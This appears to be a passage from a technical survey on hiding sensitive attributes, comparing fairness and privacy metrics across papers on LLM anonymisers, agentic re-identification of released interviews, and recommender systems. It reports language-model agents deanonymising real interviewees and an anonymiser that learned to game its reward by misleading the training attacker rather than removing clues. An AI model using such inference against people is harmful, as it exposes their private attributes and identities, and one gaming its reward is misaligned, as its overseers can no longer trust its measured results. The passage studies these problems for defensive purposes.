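A language model can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing without training on labelled examples, which removes much of the attacker's work. In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) gave GPT-4 comments written in the voices of invented people. GPT-4 inferred attributes such as age, location, income and marital status with an average accuracy of 62.5%. Its accuracy was 84.6% on comments that revealed the attributes through context rather than explicit words.

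The defence resembles training against an adversary, with text in place of Z:

1. An attacker model reads the text and guesses the author's attributes, giving reasons.
2. An anonymiser rewrites the passages that gave the author away.
3. A judge scores how readable the new version is and how much of the meaning survives.
4. The steps repeat until the attacker finds nothing more or the rounds run out.

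Kim and colleagues ran these rounds with GPT-4o and used the records to train a small model that does all three jobs on the user's own computer. The small model changed "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which no longer suggests a software developer. A commercial redaction tool left the original sentence unchanged because it contains no name, place or number.

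After three rounds, GPT-4's accuracy was 26.3% on the ordinary comments and 50.5% on the harder ones. On the ordinary comments, its accuracy on location fell from 46% to 1%, but its accuracy on age rose from 41% to 46%. *AgentStealth* (2025) also trains a small anonymiser, using feedback from the model's own fine-tuned attacks, and reports anonymisation 12.3% better than earlier methods.

*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) trains the anonymiser by reinforcement learning. The anonymiser writes eight versions of each text, and a frozen copy of the model it started from scores them as both attacker and judge. The final test used a stronger attacker, GLM-5, whose accuracy fell from 62.0% to 19.5% on the ordinary comments and from 78.1% to 33.2% on the harder ones. However, the rewriting was heavy. On a scale where the original text scores 1 for preservation of meaning, the judge gave the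 rewrites 0.42 on the ordinary comments and 0.36 on the harder ones.

An early version of the reward penalised only correct guesses, so the anonymiser learned to reword a clue just enough to mislead the training attacker, without removing it. On the harder comments, GLM-5 recovered 43.0% of the attributes from these texts, compared with 37.7% when the reward penalised every confident guess. Part of the difference may come from lighter editing, since the first version also kept more of the meaning. But Roy and Boddeti found the same problem with encoders trained to make the attacker wrong rather than uncertain.

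Some misleading clues may remain even in the final version. GLM-5 named the author's gender correctly in only 25% of the ordinary comments, half the rate expected from random guessing. Either it often gave no usable answer or the texts misled it. If they misled it, an attacker trained on such texts could learn to reverse the misleading clues. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained their final attacker on rewritten text, so in this respect both used frozen attackers, though very capable ones.

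### Data that nobody can recall

Attackers' methods keep improving after data is released, while the data stays the same. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from identification, which is a different attack from attribute inference. It tested language-model agents on film ratings that Netflix published without names for a competition in 2006. Given the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, while a classical matching method identified 56.0%.

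Identification can also follow soon after a release. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. The following month, Li (2026) reported in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* linking 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, using widely available models with web search.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, then took 53 interviews from the same release that an agent had already identified, and anonymised them in several ways. Their own method, AURA, first uses web search to find which details could identify each speaker. The table shows how many of the 53 speakers each attacker still identified, with ranges for different versions of AURA:

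| Anonymisation | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing names and other explicit identifiers | 26 | 40 | 27 |
| Rewriting against an attacker, for eight fixed attributes | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| AURA, with attributes chosen for each interview | 2–4 | 6–7 | 0–3 |

A data owner who had tested the first method only with GPT-5.1 would have expected about half of these speakers to be identifiable, but GPT-5.4-mini identified three quarters. Li and colleagues say their results do not establish protection against future models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) also warns that a pseudonymous account becomes easier to link to its owner with every post.

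Adding noise can limit what future attackers recover as well, but it can also remove useful information. In Li and colleagues' tests, a rewriter based on differential privacy allowed no identifications at its strictest setting, but it also kept none of the information they wanted to preserve. Even that setting, ε = 10 for each word, gives only a weak formal guarantee, so the protection came mostly from destroying the text.

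A lender that uses a decision rule is in an easier position. It can count approvals by group next month and again next year, and the parity gap depends on those decisions, not on how well anybody can infer sex from the data. If the gap grows, the lender can change the rule, although this doesn't undo past refusals. By contrast, an advertiser who works out the shopper's age has no reason to tell her or the data owner, and the owner can stop sharing new records but can't recall the old ones.

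If a credit bureau shares a representation Z with banks and its tests missed a trace of sex in Z, a bank could learn to use that trace, and the bureau couldn't take the data back. But a regulator with group labels could still find the effect in the bank's approvals and order the bank to change its rule.

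## Why results from the two literatures are hard to compare

Cerrato and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test, "fair allocation" and "invariant representations", and a system can pass either one and fail the other. A fair-allocation test compares the decisions Ŷ between groups, as when a regulator counts a bank's approvals by group. An invariant-representation test trains a new classifier to predict the sensitive attribute S from the representation Z, as when a credit bureau attacks its own representation.

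Their results depended considerably on the choice of test. Their eight methods performed about equally well on fair allocation, but under automated attack, half of them hid S and the other half often failed to. They suggest this is partly because, when Y and S are associated, a model that predicts Y badly also tends to have a small parity gap. For example, a lender who tosses a coin for each applicant has no parity gap, whatever Z contains.

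Published experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | Common in fairness papers | Common in privacy papers |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Parity gap or odds gap | An attacker's accuracy |
| Where | The prediction Ŷ | The representation Z |
| Against whom | The model that makes the decisions | An attacker who wants to know S |
| What counts as useful | Accuracy on one known target | Closeness to X, or accuracy on several targets |
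| What the settings are tuned for | A small gap with good accuracy | A weak attack with good usefulness |

Many papers combine features of the fairness and privacy literatures, so the word "fair" or "private" in a title is a poor guide to what the researchers measured.

### One method in two tables

Klein and Nabi tested focal entropy for both purposes. Their table headed "Fair classification" lists only accuracy on the target and an attacker's accuracy on S. The parity and odds gaps are in a separate table, which has no attacker. Adult is the only dataset that appears in both. The figures below are for focal entropy and a selection of its rivals:

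| Method | Target accuracy, attack table | Attacker's accuracy for sex | Target accuracy, fairness table | Odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal entropy | 85% | 62% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Orthogonal disentangled representations | 85% | 68% | 79% | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Maximum entropy | 85% | 65% | – | – | – |
| Learned fair representations | 82% | 67% | – | – | – |
| FADES | – | – | 85% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
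| FFVAE | – | – | 80% | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Only the top two methods have figures for both privacy and fairness. Orthogonal disentangled representations predicts income with 85% accuracy in one table and 79% in the other, so the two results can't come from the same trained model. Klein and Nabi followed a different earlier paper's set-up for each table, and apparently chose different settings too. The figures therefore don't show that a single focal-entropy encoder had both an attacker accuracy of 62% and a parity gap of 0.13.

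The parity gap does give some information about privacy. With a gap of 0.13, an attacker who sees only the decisions can predict sex with a balanced accuracy of 56.5%, so the encoder in the fairness table did not hide sex completely.

The sensitive attribute can also change within one paper. Using the CelebA photographs, Klein and Nabi hide the person's identity in their privacy experiment, but use gender as S and smiling as Y in their fairness experiment. In the fairness experiment, the ranking of methods also depends on the metric. Focal entropy had the highest accuracy (98%) and the smallest odds gap (0.02) of the seven methods, but its parity gap of 0.14 tied for the largest.

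### Accuracy below the majority share

Focal entropy's 62% is the lowest attacker accuracy in the Adult column, which makes it look like the best protection. But about 67.5% of the people in Adult are men, so an attacker who always answers "man" does better. The table compares this attacker with two others who score 62%:

| Attacker | Men identified correctly | Women identified correctly | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
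|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "man" | 100% | 0% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Answers "man" at random 84% of the time | 84% | 16% | 62% | 50% |
| Uses a real trace of sex in Z | 52% | 83% | 62% | 67.5% |

The attackers in the last two rows have the same plain accuracy, but one has learned nothing about the sensitive attribute and the other has learned a lot. On Adult, an attacker with 62% plain accuracy can have a balanced accuracy anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

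Apart from chance variation in the test sample, the best possible attacker never scores below the majority share, because it can always guess the majority group. An attacker that scores lower is therefore not the most accurate one possible. It may have memorised its training examples, or trained on equal numbers of men and women and so answered "woman" more often. Neither explanation means that Z contains less information about sex. Every method in Klein and Nabi's Adult column scored between 62% and 68%, so their ranking may reflect little more than how often each attacker answered "woman".

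Plain accuracy can miss a leak that shows up in the parity gap. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 20% of the men in Adult and 7% of the women. An attacker who sees only these predictions maximizes plain accuracy by answering "man" for everyone, because men are the majority both among people with a predicted high income and among the rest. This gives a plain accuracy of 67.5%, the same as without the predictions. An attacker who answers "man" for a predicted high income and "woman" otherwise would have a balanced accuracy of 56.5%, above the 50% chance level.

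The choice of attacker matters as well as the choice of score. Klein and Nabi's table gives 67% for learned fair representations on Adult, which suggests that the attacker found nothing. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used a random forest to recover sex from the same method's representation of the same dataset with 98% accuracy. The settings may have differed, but a reader who saw only the 67% would have no reason to suspect such a large leak.

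### Copied figures and a change of attribute

Klein and Nabi took the results for competing methods from earlier papers, as researchers often do, but some of their figures differ from those first reported. On the German credit records, Roy and Boddeti, who proposed maximum-entropy training, reported 86.3% accuracy for the target and 72.7% for the attacker. Klein and Nabi list 72% and 80% for the same method. On photographs of faces under different lighting, Roy and Boddeti's attacker recovered the lighting in 40% of cases, but Klein and Nabi list 57%. A rerun with other settings could explain the differences, but all three make maximum-entropy training look worse.

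(The lighting experiment also appears under "Fair classification", although no one discriminates against people because a lamp was on their left.)

A further problem with the German records is that some of the published figures may be about age, even where the text says gender. Both papers name gender as S. About 69% of the people in this dataset are men, so always guessing the majority gender should be right about 69% of the time. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021), which reports on the same benchmark, puts random chance at around 81%. This matches the share of people in the dataset who are over 25, and some fairness papers use age as the sensitive attribute for these records.

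The meaning of the results depends on whether the older figures are for gender or age. In Klein and Nabi's table, attackers reach about 80% accuracy against most of the older methods and 70% against focal entropy. If S is gender throughout, the older methods leak a good deal, and the attack on focal entropy is barely more accurate than always guessing the majority group. If the older figures are for age, 80% is roughly the majority group's share, so they are not evidence of a leak. A table of counts for S in the test data would have settled the question.

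Accuracy on the target also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. About 70% of the people in the German records have good credit, so a model with 72% accuracy has learned little about credit risk.

### Three recommender systems and one set of film ratings

Recommender systems allow a closer comparison because three teams tried to hide gender using the same public data, the MovieLens-1M film ratings. The data covers 6,040 users, 71.7% of them men. A recommender turns each user's history into an embedding, a representation Z, and uses it to predict which films the user will like.

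*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) uses gradient reversal to train embeddings against adversaries that predict gender and age, and presents this mainly as privacy protection. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) also uses gradient reversal on embeddings, but presents it as bias mitigation and measures bias by the attacker's accuracy.

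Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, draw on both literatures and train no adversary. They change the history itself before any recommender receives it:

1. For each film, take the share of men who watched it minus the share of women who did, and divide by the larger share. A film watched by 30% of men and 10% of women scores 0.67 for men and −0.67 for women.
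2. Average these scores over each user's films, using the score for the user's own gender.
3. For users with an above-average result, pick the most stereotypical films, up to 10% of the history, and remove each with a probability equal to its score.

The table shows what each team measured. For Resheff and colleagues, it uses the setting they highlight. For Escobedo and colleagues, it uses the version that removes films, with the same type of recommender that Ganhör and colleagues used.

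| | Resheff and colleagues | Ganhör and colleagues | Escobedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Embedding | Embedding | History of films |
| Plain accuracy for gender, before and after | 77.0% → 71.3% | 69.2% → 56.5% | Not reported |
| Balanced accuracy for gender, before and after | Not reported | 70.7% → 57.2% | 61.8% → 56.6% |
| Measure of usefulness | Whether the last film watched is in the top ten | Ranking quality (NDCG) and recall | Ranking quality (NDCG) |
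| Usefulness, before and after | 3.05% → 2.88% | NDCG 0.621 → 0.593 | NDCG 0.365 → 0.359 |
| Quality for men and women separately | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant films near the top of the list.

Ganhör and colleagues' lower plain accuracy for the attacker (56.5%, against 71.3% for Resheff and colleagues) is not evidence that they hid gender better. Their attacker still had a balanced accuracy of 57.2%, so gender was partly recoverable even though the plain accuracy was 15 points below the majority share. On their unprotected embeddings, the attacker's balanced accuracy was 70.7%, but its plain accuracy was 69.2%, also below the majority share. A recommender with no protection would therefore have passed by the standard that Resheff and colleagues used.

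Resheff and colleagues tried several kinds of attacker on the finished embeddings. For gender, most scored within a tenth of a percentage point of 71.7%, the score an attacker would get by always answering "man". Without balanced accuracy, readers can't tell whether any trace of gender remained.

The balanced accuracies after protection, 57.2% and 56.6%, are nearly equal, but they come from attackers of different strength. An embedding is computed from the user's history, so the best possible attack on histories must do at least as well as the best possible attack on embeddings. Before protection, however, the attack on histories reached only 61.8%, while the attack on embeddings reached 70.7%. The teams split the data differently, which may explain some of this gap, but the attacker Escobedo and colleagues trained probably missed much of what can be inferred from the histories.

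Escobedo and colleagues also tried adding films unusual for the user's gender instead of removing typical ones. This raised the attacker's balanced accuracy to 83%, and to 88% in a variant that always picked the most extreme films. They suspect the choice of candidate films caused the increase. A likely explanation is that men and women received different additions, so an attacker trained on the altered histories could learn to recognise the additions.

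Usefulness is also hard to compare. The same type of recommender on the same ratings has an NDCG of 0.621 in one paper and 0.365 in another, even before either team modified it. The drop that Resheff and colleagues report, from 3.05% to 2.88%, amounts to about ten of 6,040 users, too few to show that protecting privacy made the recommendations any less useful.

Resheff and colleagues also offer a theorem on that cost. In the notation used here, it states that

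if I(Y;Ŷ) > H(Y|S), then I(S;Ŷ) > 0

If a prediction carries more information about the outcome Y than H(Y|S), the uncertainty left in Y once the sensitive attribute S is known, it must also carry information about S. In the lending population, H(Y|S) is 0.926 bits and a perfect predictor carries 0.993 bits, so it must reveal something about the group. The paper concludes that any meaningful recommender leaks information about S, but the condition is much harder to meet for films. Knowing that a user is a woman barely reduces the uncertainty about what she will watch. A system that puts the right film in its top ten 3% of the time carries far less information than the condition requires, so the theorem doesn't show that it must reveal gender.

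None of the three teams checked whether women get recommendations as good as men's. Resheff and colleagues argue that an attribute absent from the embedding can't affect the outcome. Complete removal would give men and women the same mix of recommendations, which is a form of demographic parity, but that mix could suit men better if their tastes differ from women's on average and most users are men. All three teams had the labels to check this by computing NDCG separately for each group.

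### What the settings were tuned for

Adversarial methods have many settings, and researchers usually report the version that did best on some criterion. For their attack table, Klein and Nabi searched for the highest ratio of target accuracy to attacker accuracy. This criterion rewards pushing attacker accuracy below the majority share. A model with 80% target accuracy and 62% attacker accuracy has a ratio of 1.29, which beats the 1.27 of a model with 85% and 67%. On Adult, the search could therefore select a model with five points less target accuracy only because its attacker did worse than a constant answer.

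Ganhör and colleagues documented a similar effect in their own work. They chose the ordinary recommender from the training round with the best NDCG. They chose the protected one from the round in which the training adversary did worst, which was usually near the end, after overtraining had begun to degrade the recommendations. In this comparison, NDCG was 0.621 for the ordinary recommender and 0.593 for the protected one. But the ordinary recommender also fell to 0.591 when trained to the last round, so hiding gender did not measurably reduce NDCG beyond the effect of the longer training.

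Tuning can also hide failures. Resheff and colleagues found that their method made gender easier to infer when they used embeddings of 50 numbers and a large adversary weight, raising the attacker's accuracy from 77.8% to 86.0%. They suspect that training diverged. This failure is visible only because they published results for the whole grid of settings. When a paper reports only its best setting, readers can't tell whether a small change might make the leak worse than it would be with no protection.

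### A fairness experiment with a balanced attack

Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, come closer to answering both questions. In their setting, a bank, an employer and a credit bureau hold different columns of data about the same people and train a lending model without pooling them. Their fairness goal is that the decision about a person should stay the same when their sensitive attribute is changed, along with only those other features that a written policy allows to change. They measure the flip rate, the share of people whose decision changes under this test. On the German credit records, with age as the sensitive attribute, their method had a flip rate of 0.09%, compared with 0.68% to 1.56% for four rival methods.

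They then trained an attacker to infer the age group from the finished representations and tested it on equal numbers from both groups. On such a test set, plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same, and guessing scores 50%. The attacker's accuracy depended heavily on how long it trained:

| Passes through the attacker's training data | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasif and colleagues' method | 53.1% | 53.5% | 56.2% | 57.9% |
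| Range for the four rivals | 52.6–54.0% | 53.5–56.2% | 57.9–59.8% | 62.0–62.5% |

After the attacker had trained for 10 passes, there was no real difference between the methods. After 80, the new method leaked less, and the margin was fairly convincing over 30 runs. Wasif and colleagues chose when to stop training the model by prediction quality and decision stability, so they had not tuned it to defeat this attacker. But the attacker was still improving at 80 passes, so the final figures may understate the leak for every method.

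The fairness half of the comparison is still incomplete because Wasif and colleagues ran the attack only on the German records and report parity and odds gaps only for US census data, with race as S. When predicting income from the census data, their method had a lower flip rate than its rivals (0.20% against 0.32% to 0.79%), but its parity gap was nearly the same (0.577 against 0.576 to 0.583). They acknowledge that stable individual decisions don't guarantee parity. These gaps measure the largest difference between any two of about nine racial groups, so they aren't comparable with the 0.13 that Klein and Nabi report for two sexes.

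### Measurements that would answer both questions

Cerrato and colleagues recommend testing every method for both fair allocation and invariant representations. For a yes-or-no decision and a sensitive attribute with two values, one experiment could do this by reporting the following for the same finished encoder and the same test data:

1. **The number of people in each combination of S, Y and Ŷ.** These eight counts give the base rates, the majority share, the accuracy in each group and every version of the parity and odds gaps.
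2. **The balanced accuracy of attacks on Z.** The researchers should train several kinds of attacker on the finished representations, and use separate validation data to choose the strongest.
3. **The same attacks with Y alone, and with Z and Y together.** The difference shows what Z adds for a recipient who already knows the outcomes, such as a bank with repayment records.
4. **The same attacks on X.** If an attack on X does worse than an attack on Z, the attackers are too weak to support any claim about privacy.
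5. **Accuracy in each group on a target that played no part in training.** A data owner who doesn't know what recipients will predict needs this. A lender with one fixed task can leave it out.

Researchers should repeat the measurements over several runs and with several weights on removing S, and state how they chose any setting they highlight. This needs no new methods, and most of the computation goes into training the attackers.

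Three lenders from the population of 1,000 show why the list needs both the counts and the attacks. An attacker who knows only Y achieves 65% balanced accuracy against each of them. The odds gap here is the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Lender | Parity gap | Odds gap | Attack on Z | Attack on Z and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts perfectly, with Z = Y | 0.30 | 0 | 65% | 65% |
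| Approves 225 sure repayers in group 0 and 225 random people in group 1, with Z = Ŷ | 0 | 0.45 | 50% | 66.5% |
| Makes the same decisions, but Z also records the group | 0 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |

The last two lenders approve the same people, so their eight counts are identical. Only the attacks show that one of them is disclosing every applicant's group.
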